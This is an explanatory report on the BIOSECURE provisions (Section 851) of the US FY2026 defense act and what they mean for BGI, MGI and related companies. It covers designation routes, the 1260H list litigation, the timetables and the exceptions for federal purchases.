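# The BIOSECURE provisions of the FY2026 US defense act and what they mean for BGI and MGI

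## BGI, MGI and the removal of company names from the law

Section 851 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 limits what federal agencies, their contractors and the recipients of federal grants and loans may buy from certain foreign biotechnology suppliers. The law calls these suppliers "biotechnology companies of concern" (here, "companies of concern"). Congress debated the measure in its previous session as the BIOSECURE Act. The version that failed then (the 2024 bill) named five companies, including the Chinese genomics group BGI, its affiliate MGI and the US sequencing company Complete Genomics. The version that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 names no companies, but this changed little for BGI and MGI because both were already on a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants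 With Biotechnology Companies of Concern* explains that Section 851 treats companies on that list as companies of concern.

The Defense Department's list is known as the 1260H list, after the section of the fiscal 2021 defense act that requires it. The department publishes the list every year. It need not warn a company before listing it, according to Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions* (2025). Most of the companies on the list have nothing to do with biology; Campbell and van der Kley mention telecoms, aviation and facial recognition in *The final BIOSECURE Act*.

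Section 851 requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees agencies, to publish the list of companies of concern, starting from names that the Secretary of Defense suggests. That detail comes from the U.S. Senate's *BIOSECURE Act of 2025* (2025), a standalone bill whose terms appear to match Section 851. Senators Gary Peters and Bill Hagerty introduced the bill a week before the signing.

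The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook for federal purchasing, and agencies write its clauses into their contracts. The prohibitions start only after the council in charge of the FAR revises it. Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025) gives a timeline of these steps. The president's signature therefore did not by itself prohibit any BGI or MGI product.

### What the three companies sell

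BGI began in 1999 as the Beijing Genomics Institute, a research center whose founders wanted China to take part in the Human Genome Project. It moved to Shenzhen in 2007 and became a private company. Today the group sells DNA sequencing services and health tests. The best known test is NIFTY, which screens for chromosomal disorders during pregnancy. BGI Genomics, a subsidiary that has traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange since 2017, runs much of the testing and sequencing business.

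MGI makes gene sequencers, the machines laboratories use to read DNA, and competes with the US manufacturer Illumina. It was a BGI subsidiary until BGI spun it out, and it listed in Shanghai in 2022, but the companies remain linked. In October 2026, the US government barred imports from BGI, BGI Genomics and MGI over alleged forced labor. The Department of Homeland Security described BGI at the time as holding controlling stakes in the other two, according to *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (Tang, 2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also found that BGI Genomics and MGI have overlapping leadership.

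BGI bought the California company Complete Genomics in 2013 for about $118 million, after the federal committee that reviews foreign takeovers had approved the deal. Complete Genomics later became MGI's US subsidiary. It has set up a plant in San Jose to make low- to mid-range sequencers, which Campbell and van der Kley describe as part of a strategy of localizing in the United States. They add that only a very small fraction of BGI's and MGI's business comes from the US, and they conclude that the US government's concern about the two companies is mainly about data. The economic concern, dependence on Chinese suppliers, applies more to drug manufacturing.

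### The security case against BGI

BGI's joint research with the Chinese military is the best documented part of the case against it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, counted more than a dozen joint studies over more than ten years, according to *Китай може перетворити генетичні дані американців на біозброю* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of its analysis. In some of this work, researchers used a People's Liberation Army (PLA) supercomputer to study the genetics of Tibetans and Uyghurs. The military also helped develop the NIFTY test. Senator Hagerty's office (2023) made similar points in a one-page brief against BGI and added that the company had worked with military hospitals to improve soldiers' performance.

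Some of this has an ordinary explanation. Many leading Chinese hospitals belong to the military, so a genomics company that does clinical research in China will pick up military co-authors. This explains a paper on prenatal testing better than it explains research on soldiers. The collaboration is documented, but its purpose is disputed. When one study of soldiers, on altitude sickness, drew press attention in 2021, BGI said the work had no military purpose.

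The argument about genetic data is harder to settle. Hagerty's office points to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which it reads as compelling any Chinese company to hand over information it collects. According to the think tank's analysis, BGI's privacy policy allows it to pass genetic data to state bodies when the data bear directly on China's national security or defense. BGI has said that the Chinese authorities never asked it for NIFTY data for security or defense purposes and that it never provided any. It has also said that data from overseas prenatal test samples are kept in Hong Kong and destroyed after five years. The law and the policy are good reasons for caution, but they are not evidence that BGI transferred data, and outsiders cannot easily check its denial.

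The main official document on Americans' data is a fact sheet by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), the US agency that coordinates counterintelligence. NCSC (2021) described two ways Chinese companies gained access to such data. They bought American companies, and the fact sheet's first example is BGI's purchase of Complete Genomics. They also formed partnerships with US hospitals and universities, which wanted cheap sequencing and could get it from subsidized Chinese firms. The agency mentioned BGI's February 2020 announcement that it could sequence a human genome for $100. It acknowledged that the partnerships had expanded what the American institutions could do, while the Chinese side gained more genetic data from more varied populations, which is useful for new medical products.

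BGI Group replies that it does not serve patients in the United States and has no access to Americans' genetic data, and it calls allegations to the contrary unfounded. This reply conflicts less with the NCSC fact sheet than it seems to, because BGI is describing its current access, while the NCSC was describing access that Chinese companies as a group had gained up to 2021. The fact sheet's passage on hospital partnerships does not show which American records, if any, reached BGI.

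BGI also describes itself as privately owned. CSET reports that a majority of the shareholders of BGI Genomics and MGI have ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and that several government guidance funds (state-backed investment funds) finance both companies. Again, both statements can be true, because BGI's co-founder Wang Jian reportedly held about 85% of the parent in 2018, while the state money CSET describes went into the two companies below it. CSET also treats BGI as Beijing's chosen champion in genomics, much as Huawei was in 5G, which is a fairly plausible interpretation of the funding and personnel. Hagerty's office goes further, charging that the party uses BGI to acquire or steal foreign technology and to amass foreigners' genomes.

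The weakest part of the case against BGI concerns weapons. Hagerty's brief cites a 2017 text from the PLA's National Defense University on "specific ethnic genetic attacks" in future wars, and the think tank's analysis also raises the possibility of biological weapons. Military theorists' writing about future wars is evidence of their interests, but it does not show that BGI has contributed to a weapon.

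US agencies had acted against parts of the group well before Section 851. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put two BGI subsidiaries on its Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to listed companies, over genetic analysis in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. It added two more in March 2023, BGI Research and BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong), citing surveillance and repression of minorities. The Defense Department put BGI Genomics on its military list in October 2022. In these listings, the government published its conclusions but not the underlying evidence.

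BGI also questions the motive behind the legislation, pointing to lobbying records that show a large American biotechnology company has worked on it since 2023. It argues that the restrictions will stifle competition and raise health care costs. Campbell and van der Kley identify Illumina as a company that lobbied for the measure. Illumina stands to gain if laboratories stop buying MGI's machines, but that doesn't change the evidence about the military papers and the state funding.

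### Two intelligence reports that have not surfaced

Congress gave the intelligence agencies a chance to provide more information. The Peters–Hagerty text requires the Director of National Intelligence to produce two reports on multiomic data, which includes the genome and measurements of gene activity, proteins and metabolism.

The first report must cover any intelligence that federal agencies hold on "nefarious activities" by biotechnology companies with human multiomic data, including the sale or transfer of Americans' data to foreign countries. It was due 180 days after enactment, in mid-June 2026, and is due every year after that. The second must assess the risk from Americans' data that a foreign adversary collects or stores by providing biotechnology equipment or services. The Director had 270 days, until mid-September 2026, to finish the assessment and another 30 days to send it to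 Congress. The second report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, while the bill doesn't require the first to be unclassified.

As of early December 2026, neither report appears to be public, and there is no public sign that the Director has delivered either. Both go to congressional committees, which may already have them. Until something is published, the public case against BGI rests on the older material. The intelligence division of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) also calls for a National Intelligence Estimate of China's advances in biotechnology, and separately bars intelligence agencies from contracting with Chinese military companies that work in the field.

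### From the 2024 bill to Section 851

Representatives Brad Wenstrup and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the 2024 bill in the House that May. Its targets included BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics and two Chinese companies that develop and manufacture drugs under contract, WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics, according to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026). A House committee approved the bill by 40 votes to 1, and the full House passed it by 306 to 81 in September 2024, but the Senate never did. Supporters also failed to get it into the defense act for fiscal year 2025, according to Covington's *BIOSECURE Act Moves Closer to Enactment with Inclusion in FY 2026 NDAA* (2025). That mattered because Congress has passed a defense act every year for decades, and a measure included in one does not need a separate vote.

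Morrison Foerster (2025) attributes the bill's failure, despite those margins, partly to concerns about due process for the companies it targeted. The 2024 bill required OMB to list the five companies regardless of any defense they offered. Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Included in Draft National Defense Authorization Act of 2026* notes that the earlier version had no equivalent of the later procedure, in which the government tells a company why it is under suspicion and hears its reply. BGI and MGI had also published statements against their inclusion, and Complete Genomics had set up a website to fight the bill.

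The measure returned in 2025 without the company names. Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan drafted an amendment to the House's defense bill, dated 28 August. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), identifies no company and relies on the 1260H list, so the names were gone months before the final compromise. In the Senate, Hagerty and Peters had submitted their own amendment on 31 July, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints as a proposed Section 881. The Senate adopted a version of it on 9 October, according to the National Law Review (2025). Negotiators from the two chambers released their compromise on 7 December, with the provision as Section 851. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the House agreed to the whole act on 10 December by 312 to 112 and the Senate on 17 December by 77 to 20. The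 president signed it the next day.

Removing the names answered the fairness objection and also suited the government. Campbell and van der Kley point out that the change leaves officials "wiggle room" in deciding which companies to restrict, since they can add or drop one without going back to Congress.

Removing the names helped some of the five companies more than others. Neither WuXi company was on the 1260H list in December 2025, so OMB would have to make a case against each of them, or the Defense Department would have to list them, before the law could apply to them. WuXi AppTec benefited only briefly. Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg had already told Congress in a letter of 7 October 2025 that the company belonged on the list, and the department added it in June 2026.

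BGI and MGI got no such relief, because the 1260H list covers them just as the 2024 bill would have done by name. Campbell and van der Kley expect the two to become companies of concern automatically, along with FGI, BGI's forensic DNA business. "Automatically" is slightly too strong, because the Peters–Hagerty text still leaves OMB to determine that a company on the list deals in biotechnology equipment or services. MGI could hardly avoid that finding, since genetic sequencers are the first example in the bill's definition of such equipment. The new procedural protections also do little for BGI and MGI, because the text gives the right to a notice with reasons and 90 days to respond to companies that OMB designates on its own findings, not to those that come in through the 1260H list. The due process complaint of 2024 thus led to safeguards for companies like WuXi Biologics, which the 2024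 bill had also named, but BGI and MGI have to contest their listing with the Defense Department.

Campbell and van der Kley found that, of the original five companies, only BGI and MGI were on the 1260H list when the law passed, which leaves Complete Genomics off it. Under the Peters–Hagerty text, a subsidiary of a company of concern does not automatically become one. To designate Complete Genomics, OMB would have to find that the company itself operates under a foreign adversary's direction or control and poses a risk to national security.

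## How a company is designated and how it can be removed

OMB has the final say over which companies go on the list of companies of concern. The Secretary of Defense suggests the names and must coordinate with seven other officials: the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the National Cyber Director and the secretaries of health, commerce, homeland security and state. OMB must review the list at least once a year, and can then act on recommendations from any of the eight. The Defense Department has the most influence because it also writes the 1260H list, which is the main way onto OMB's list.

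### The three routes

A company qualifies by the 1260H route, subparagraph (A) of the definition, if it is on the 1260H list and is involved "to any extent" in making, distributing, providing or procuring biotechnology equipment or services. The version the Senate passed in October 2025 lacked the second condition, so a listed shipbuilder would have counted, as JD Supra's *US House Passes FY 2026 NDAA that Includes BIOSECURE* explains. The condition is still weak, because "procuring" seems to cover a company that only buys laboratory equipment. Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) notes that the covered services include data storage related to biological materials, so a listed cloud company that stores genomes for a hospital could also qualify. BGI Genomics and MGI both plainly meet the condition.

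OMB can also designate a company that is not on the 1260H list, under subparagraph (B), if it finds three things together. The Peters–Hagerty text sets them out:

- The company is under the direction or control of a foreign adversary's government, or operates on its behalf. The adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- The company has some involvement in biotechnology, by the same loose standard as on the 1260H route.
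- The company poses a risk to US national security because it does joint research with the adversary's military, internal security forces or intelligence agencies (or has their support or an affiliation with them), because it gives that government multiomic data, or because it obtains people's multiomic data without their express and informed consent.

Control is the hardest part to prove. The bill takes its definition from the rules on foreign takeovers, where control means the power to decide a company's important matters, whether or not anyone uses that power. A vaguer alternative is that the company is subject to the adversary government's "administrative governance structure", a phrase the bill doesn't define. OMB could argue that almost any large company in China meets this test, since most have Communist Party committees, but a court might be reluctant to accept a reading that excludes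 so few companies.

BGI's joint research with the Chinese military would probably satisfy the risk test for this route, but the control test would be harder to meet because Wang Jian reportedly held an 85% stake in the parent. Under the 1260H route, OMB can restrict BGI without resolving the question of control or establishing that the company passed genetic data to the Chinese government, which was the fear behind much of the debate.

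WuXi Biologics is a more natural candidate for subparagraph (B), as long as it stays off the 1260H list. It clearly works in biotechnology, but OMB would still need evidence of state control and of either military ties or misuse of data. A contract drug manufacturer probably handles much less human genetic data than a sequencing company does, so OMB would have to rely mostly on evidence of military ties.

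Under subparagraph (C), a subsidiary, parent or successor of a company of concern also becomes one, but only if OMB finds that it meets all three tests of subparagraph (B) itself. Taken literally, this adds almost nothing, since OMB could already designate any such company under (B).

"Affiliates", such as two companies with the same parent, do not appear to be covered, though law firms' summaries differ on this. The Senate's October version included them, but Morrison Foerster's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2025) reports that the negotiators dropped the word from the final text. Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026), which describes the signed act, gives the third category as "subsidiary, parent, or successor", and the Peters–Hagerty text has the same words. An affiliate can still become a company of concern, but OMB has to make the full case against it.

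Complete Genomics, for example, may no longer count as MGI's subsidiary after recent changes in its ownership. Even if it does, OMB would probably have to prove state control through MGI. OMB can restrict MGI without showing state control, so it would be making that case for the first time to restrict a company in California. Campbell and van der Kley think that a US subsidiary that operates separately from its Chinese parent may be able to avoid the restrictions, and the wording supports this reading.

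### The 1260H list of June 2026

The current 1260H list dates from 8 June 2026 and has 188 entities. The Defense Department published a version in February but then withdrew it, so for almost four months companies knew a new list was coming but not who would be on it.

The department says it listed BGI because the company is a "military-civil fusion contributor". Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. Section 1260H lets the department list companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, and also companies that contribute to China's defense industry through this policy. The second category is broad enough to include companies affiliated with China's industry ministry, and research partnerships can count as affiliation.

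BGI disputed the designation in a statement on 11 June. Its usual argument that it is privately owned does not rebut this ground, because a private company can be a contributor. BGI would have a stronger case if it disputed the link to the defense industry, for instance by arguing that its papers with military hospitals are ordinary medical research.

### Notice, replies and the December deadline

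When OMB designates a company under subparagraph (B), it must send the company a notice giving the criteria it relied on and as much of the underlying information as national security and law enforcement allow. Where practicable, OMB also suggests steps in the notice that might get the designation rescinded. If the company responds within its 90 days, OMB must pass the response to two congressional committees within a week, and it may not make the designation public until it has reviewed the response and reached a final decision.

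Companies on the 1260H route have no right to this notice. They may not see the evidence through the Defense Department's process either because, as Goodwin points out, the department doesn't have to disclose it while it deliberates. BGI could therefore first learn that it is on OMB's list when everyone else does, though it probably expects to be listed.

The Peters–Hagerty text has a smaller gap that could matter to Complete Genomics. It provides for notice of designations under subparagraph (B) but does not mention (C). A subsidiary that OMB designates as part of a corporate family might therefore get no hearing, even though OMB has to prove the same things about it. The omission may well be a drafting error. OMB could avoid the problem by sending a notice anyway or by designating the subsidiary under (B).

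OMB must publish its first list by 18 December 2026, a year after enactment. Companies have 90 days to reply to a notice, so OMB cannot properly include a company notified after 19 September on the first list if it publishes on time, unless the company replies early. OMB could publish on time with only companies from the 1260H list and add others later, or it could publish late. BGI and MGI would be on the list in either case.

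As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that OMB has published the list or sent notices to companies. Notices could have been sent without the public knowing, because the confidentiality rule would keep them out of view, though a publicly traded company would probably have to tell its investors if it received one. If OMB publishes the list late, the later deadlines will move back too, because they run from the list's publication.

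### Asking OMB for removal

Any company on OMB's list may ask to be removed, including those added because they are on the 1260H list. The company must argue that it "no longer meets the definition" of a company of concern, and OMB has 90 days to reply. BGI meets the definition as long as it is on the 1260H list and does any biotechnology, so it would have no grounds for removal until the Defense Department or a court took it off the 1260H list.

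The right would become useful if BGI won its removal from the Defense Department's 1260H list. BGI could then ask OMB to remove it too, and OMB would have to either do so or make a case under subparagraph (B), with the notice and 90 days that BGI does not get now. BGI might still not escape the restrictions.

### How WuXi AppTec got off the 1260H list

WuXi AppTec is the first example of this in biotechnology. The Defense Department listed it on 8 June 2026. In an open letter quoted in Serebrov's *Wuxi Apptec insists it's 'not a Chinese military company'*, the company called the designation "mistaken and baseless" and promised its partners it would fight. It sued the department in the federal district court in Washington on 11 June.

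On 29 June, WuXi AppTec asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks a measure while the lawsuit continues. The court heard the request on 22 July, and Chief Judge James Boasberg granted it on 7 August, 60 days after the listing. These dates come from the company's stock exchange filing, as reported by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *五角大楼将药明康德从1260H项下“中国军工企业”名单中移除* (2026).

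The judge found that the department had misread a figure about an investment fund. According to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), officials confused the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi AppTec with the share of WuXi AppTec that the fund owned. For example, a fund that puts 10% of its $100 million into a company worth $50 billion owns 0.02% of that company, so reporting a 10% stake would overstate the fund's ownership by a factor of 500.

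A blog is a weak source for a court's reasoning, but the account matches the description of the order in EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026). The judge told the department that it could designate the company again if it explained the evidence accurately. The ruling therefore concerned the quality of the department's explanation and did not decide whether WuXi AppTec has military ties.

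The department took another three months to remove the company. In its notice of 9 November, the department said the removal was "without prejudice to relisting", according to Zhang (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*). WuXi AppTec's shares rose about 6% in Hong Kong the next day. The company said in a statement, quoted in Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List* (2026), that the deputy secretary had acted to comply with the court's order, which does not suggest that the department changed its mind about the company.

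The Pentagon can list WuXi AppTec again with a better explanation, and OMB can still designate it under subparagraph (B). Barrie (2026) therefore goes too far in telling the pharmaceutical industry, in *Pentagon drops WuXi AppTec from Chinese military company list*, that the company will no longer face any US national security repercussions. But the timing of the removal was good for WuXi AppTec, because it came 39 days before OMB's deadline. *Middletown pharma plant co. removed from Pentagon blacklist* (Owens, 2026) reports that it also came shortly before the opening of the company's large new factory in Delaware.

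Novogene, a Chinese company that sequences DNA for researchers, has also sued over its listing. If it loses, it will be as exposed as BGI, since sequencing services plainly count as biotechnology. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, has obtained an injunction. Its case matters less for biotechnology, although its cloud business could bring it under Section 851 if it stored genetic data.

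### Whether the ruling helps BGI and MGI

Neither BGI nor MGI appears to have sued over its listing. The WuXi AppTec ruling would help them if they did, but probably not much.

They could use the general principle that the department has to explain its evidence accurately. Judges review these listings under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets them strike down a decision that an agency has not reasonably explained. The department has published little of its evidence on BGI, and a lawsuit would force it to defend its reasoning before a judge, even if some of the record stayed classified. The record might contain mistakes like the one about the fund.

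That mistake concerned who owned part of WuXi AppTec, so it does not apply to BGI, which the department lists as a military-civil fusion contributor and whose joint papers with military researchers are public. The case of the Chinese drone maker DJI is a closer precedent. In September 2025, Judge Paul Friedman of the same court rejected several of the department's arguments about DJI but upheld the company's listing as a contributor to China's defense industry. DJI appealed. Under Friedman's approach, the department can be wrong on some points about BGI and still win if the court upholds one sufficient ground for the listing.

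BGI and MGI would also find it harder than WuXi AppTec to get a preliminary injunction, which requires showing that the company will suffer irreparable harm without it. WuXi AppTec depends heavily on American drug companies, which could take their business elsewhere during the lawsuit, while BGI and MGI do only a very small part of their business in the United States. BGI Genomics has also been on the military list since October 2022, and a judge would want to know why the harm had become urgent after four years. The companies could correctly answer that Section 851 attached more serious consequences to an old listing, but its prohibitions have not started yet.

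## Whether and when a purchase from BGI or MGI is barred

Section 851 does not yet bar anyone from buying from BGI or MGI. Once its prohibitions start, they will apply only to purchases that involve federal money or a federal contract, so they will not restrict a purely private purchase, such as a fertility clinic buying an MGI sequencer with its own money. A separate ban, Section 805, has stopped the Defense Department from signing new contracts with either company since June 2026. The October 2026 import ban that Tang reported can also block goods that Section 851 allows.

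Once OMB lists BGI and MGI, as it almost certainly will because both are on the 1260H list, a buyer can work through five questions in order:

1. Does the purchase involve federal money or a federal contract? If not, Section 851 does not apply.
2. Is the item "biotechnology equipment or service"? Gene sequencers are.
3. Will the buyer use the item in performing the federal contract, or pay for it from the federal grant or loan?
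4. When did the buyer acquire the item, and under what agreement?
5. Does an exception or a waiver apply?

### What the law prohibits

The enacted text appears as a note in Counsel Stack's online edition of *41 U.S.C. § 3708 (Protests)*. Its definition of equipment covers any device "designed for use" in researching, developing, producing or analyzing biological materials, along with components, accessories and the software needed to run it. Services include analysis, data storage related to biological materials, and disease detection. MGI's sequencers, BGI's sequencing service and the NIFTY test all clearly fit. An ordinary office computer does not, even in a genetics laboratory. The definition doesn't mention reagents, the chemicals a sequencer uses up with each run, so their status is less clear, but a reagent kit made for one model of sequencer is probably an accessory. OMB can also add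 products on national security grounds.

The simplest prohibition applies to agencies' own purchases. A federal agency may not "procure or obtain" biotechnology equipment or services that a company of concern produces or provides. Baker McKenzie lists the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health among the agencies covered. An agency can't avoid the rule by buying an MGI machine from an American distributor, because MGI would still have produced it. But the rule does not mention use, so an agency laboratory could keep running an MGI sequencer it already owned.

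Under a different rule for contractors, an agency may not sign, extend or renew a contract with a company that uses such equipment or services to perform it, or that hires someone else for work it knows will require them. Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025) explains that "contract" here means one under the FAR, or one of the more flexible research agreements that the Defense Department can sign outside it. The FAR applies to nearly all federal purchasing, according to Ropes & Gray.

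The words "in performance of the contract" limit this rule considerably. Latham & Watkins notes that a company does not lose its federal contracts simply because it does business with a company of concern. Goodwin warns that companies engaged with such suppliers will be "completely cut off" from federal funding if they do not comply, but to comply, a company only has to keep the supplier out of its federal work.

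Complying may be difficult for a company that doesn't know where its federal work involves biology. The Government Contractor's *Supply Chain Hide-And-Seek* (2026) gives the example of a defense contractor that relies on an outside laboratory for medical readiness testing. It predicts that contractors will have to certify that they use nothing from a company of concern, and a contractor can't safely sign that without asking the laboratory what machines it uses. McDermott's *BIOSECURE and the shift to secure biotech supply chains* predicts that agencies will enforce the rule by rejecting bids, declining to renew contracts or refusing to pay the costs of work that breaks it.

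For grants and loans, the prohibition applies to the federal funds. A recipient may not use them to "procure, obtain, or use" biotechnology equipment or services from a company of concern, and an agency may not pay them out for that purpose. Recipients also may not use the funds to hire a company that falls under the contractor rule. Medicare payments to a private hospital are probably neither a grant nor a contract of the kind the law describes, so treating Medicare patients should not by itself restrict what the hospital buys.

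### The timetable

The prohibitions start only after three other steps, each with its own deadline. If officials take the full time allowed for each step, the dates are as follows.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| OMB publishes the list of companies of concern | 18 December 2026 |
| OMB issues guidance, 180 days after the list | 16 June 2027 |
| The FAR council revises the FAR, one year after the guidance | 16 June 2028 |
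| Prohibitions start for companies from the 1260H list, including BGI and MGI, 60 days after the revision | 15 August 2028 |
| Prohibitions start for other companies of concern, 90 days after the revision | 14 September 2028 |
| Protection of earlier contracts ends, five years after the revision | 16 June 2033 |

Akin's *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2025) gives the same sequence by month. Officials can act sooner, which would bring the later dates forward, or miss deadlines, which would push them back. Arnold & Porter thought the prohibitions could start as early as 2027. The law has no fallback date, so the prohibitions will not start until the council revises the FAR.

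It is not entirely clear what counts as a revision. Agencies have lately used temporary instructions called class deviations to apply rewritten parts of the FAR before the official code changes. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), for example, Defense Department buyers use a new version of the part on supply chain security in place of the codified one. (Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) If agencies implement Section 851 this way, contractors may dispute whether the 60 days have begun.

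### Purchases made before the start date

For contractors, the prohibition applies only to equipment and services they acquire after the start date, so a machine they bought earlier is exempt for as long as they keep it.

The five-year protection covers goods and services delivered after the start date under an agreement signed before it. If a contractor signs a ten-year supply agreement with MGI in 2027, for example, it could use whatever MGI delivers under that agreement for federal work until June 2033, including deliveries under options negotiated in advance. After that, it would have to stop using everything delivered since August 2028 for federal work.

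Law firms disagree about whether this protection covers BGI and MGI. Latham & Watkins and Baker McKenzie say that it excludes contracts with companies that were on the 1260H list when the act became law on 18 December 2025, as BGI and MGI were. Akin describes the protection without this exclusion, as does Covington's *BIOSECURE Act Moves Closer to Enactment* (2025). The enacted text supports Akin and Covington. It applies the protection to all companies of concern, including those from the 1260H list, and doesn't mention the date of enactment. A contractor with a lot of money at stake might still want to see OMB's guidance before relying on the protection.

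The five-year provision does not protect agencies' own purchases, because it does not cover the direct-purchase rule. An agency with a long-term MGI supply contract would have to stop taking deliveries on the rule's start date unless it had a waiver.

Grant recipients are worse off than contractors, at least on paper. The ban on using grant money to "procure, obtain, or use" equipment doesn't exempt items acquired earlier. Nor is it covered by the five-year provision, which applies only to the related ban on hiring companies that fall under the contractor rule. Read literally, this means that after August 2028 a university could not charge a federal grant for a technician's time running an MGI sequencer from 2020, even though a contractor could keep using an identical machine for federal work.

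The commentary does little to settle this. Goodwin says that the five-year protection covers "certain pass-through prohibitions", which fits the text but does not mention the consequence for grants. MichBio's *Congress Enacts BIOSECURE Act*, a summary from Michigan's bioscience industry association, describes existing grants and loans as generally protected for up to five years, which is more generous than the text. Congress may not have intended to treat universities more strictly than defense contractors. OMB could soften the difference by reading "use" narrowly, for instance as covering only fees for access to a machine, but it would have a harder time adding a five-year protection that Congress left out. Until OMB issues its guidance, a cautious university would plan to run its MGI machines on money other than federal grants.

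Another provision, the safe harbor, exempts equipment and services that companies of concern used to provide but no longer do. If MGI sold a line of sequencers to a company not on the list, that company's machines would not count as MGI's. It is less clear whether the safe harbor also covers a model that MGI has discontinued. The wording fits, and Latham & Watkins reads it as allowing owners to keep using equipment that a company of concern no longer produces. That reading would let a university use grant money to run an MGI machine once MGI had stopped making the model, which would close much of the gap for grants. But it would also let agencies buy discontinued MGI machines second-hand, which seems an odd result for a security law.

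### Waivers and exceptions

An agency head can waive the prohibitions case by case, with OMB's approval, for up to 365 days. The agency can extend the waiver once, for up to 180 days, if that serves national security. It must coordinate the extension with the Secretary of Defense and notify Congress of both the waiver and the extension. A waiver granted on 15 August 2028 would run out in February 2030 at the latest, more than three years before the protection of earlier contracts ends. A contractor that depends on MGI supplies would do much better with a supply agreement signed in time than with a waiver.

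The first 365 days of a waiver require only OMB's approval and a justification to Congress. The act requires an extension to be in the national security interest, but Sidley describes that test as applying to waivers in general.

The law also has four standing exceptions, which do not require anyone's permission:

- US intelligence activities.
- Health care overseas for federal employees, members of the armed forces and their dependents, and for some contractors' staff. A military clinic in Asia could send blood samples to a local hospital that uses MGI machines. Agencies can also get a separate waiver for overseas care that falls outside the exception.
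- Human multiomic data that someone compiled lawfully and that is publicly or commercially available. A federally funded researcher can therefore download a public set of human genomes that BGI sequenced. The exception does not mention plant or animal data, though Congress can hardly have meant to guard rice genomes more closely than human ones.
- Medical products that an agency buys in direct response to a declared public health emergency. In the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, this would have covered BGI's test kits.

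### The Defense Department's separate ban

Section 805 of the defense act for fiscal year 2024 bars the Defense Department from signing, renewing or extending contracts with companies on the 1260H list, whatever they sell. The ban took effect on 30 June 2026, so a military hospital can no longer buy a sequencer directly from MGI. It also covers companies that a listed company controls. If MGI controls Complete Genomics, the Defense Department cannot sign a contract with Complete Genomics either, even without a finding from OMB.

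The department's *Class Deviation* memo exempts contracts that the department awarded before 30 June 2026, even if it later extends or renews them. The memo also exempts components and intelligence activities. A July revision made changes on Alibaba and cybersecurity but announced none to this ban. Both versions also implement section 851 of the previous year's defense act, which is easy to confuse with the biotechnology law. That section bars the department from contracting with companies that hire lobbyists for Chinese military companies.

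For now, the department can apparently still buy an MGI machine from an independent distributor, since its contract would be with the distributor. This carries some risk because Holland & Knight (2026) read the ban as also covering subcontracts with listed companies, and a distributor's purchase from MGI could count as one. However, the memo's instruction on the ban concerns only awarding contracts, while its separate ban on buying munitions from Chinese military companies expressly includes subcontracts "at any tier".

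From 30 June 2027, the ban also covers goods and services that incorporate those of listed companies, according to the Department of War's *NDAA Section 805 Inquiries*. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by Covington's lawyers, calls the wording unclear but suggests that, because the statute exempts components, the ban is aimed at listed companies' own products, including those that someone else sells. That reading would rule out buying the MGI machine from the distributor. It is harder to tell whether the ban covers a laboratory report that a contractor produced on an MGI sequencer, since the department would receive the report but not the machine.

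The department can waive Section 805 for companies that explain why they need more time and submit a plan to phase out the listed supplier. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary for industrial base policy, has warned contractors that waiting until 2027 to ask for a waiver will be painful, according to Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026).

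### Four purchases

A veterans' hospital that wants an MGI sequencer comes under the direct-purchase rule because it belongs to the VA. Section 851 allows the purchase until the prohibitions start, on 15 August 2028 at the latest, and Section 805 doesn't apply because the VA is not part of the Defense Department. The import ban may still keep the machine out of the country. The sequencer would probably be a poor investment anyway, because after the start date the hospital could keep running it but could not buy more MGI reagents, even under a supply contract from 2027. The hospital would need a waiver, a large stockpile or compatible reagents from another company.

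If a defense contractor tests water on military bases with an MGI machine it bought in 2025, the machine is exempt from Section 851 because the contractor acquired it before the start date. That exemption does not expire, but the contractor may need the invoice to prove the date. Reagents, software and repairs that it acquires from MGI after August 2028 are not exempt unless they come under an agreement it signed earlier, and that exemption ends in June 2033. The Defense Department may object sooner under Section 805 if it decides that test results "include" MGI's equipment.

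A university may pay BGI for sequencing from a federal grant today but must stop on the start date, even under an earlier agreement. If it signed a three-year agreement in January 2028, it could charge BGI's bills to the grant for about seven months and would then have to pay them from other funds, such as a private foundation's money. The law does not prevent the university from using those other funds, even for work by the same scientists in the same building.

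The university might instead use the grant to hire an American laboratory that runs MGI machines. BGI would not be providing the service, but the university would arguably be spending grant money to use MGI equipment. The text can be read as barring or allowing this, and OMB's guidance could usefully settle which.

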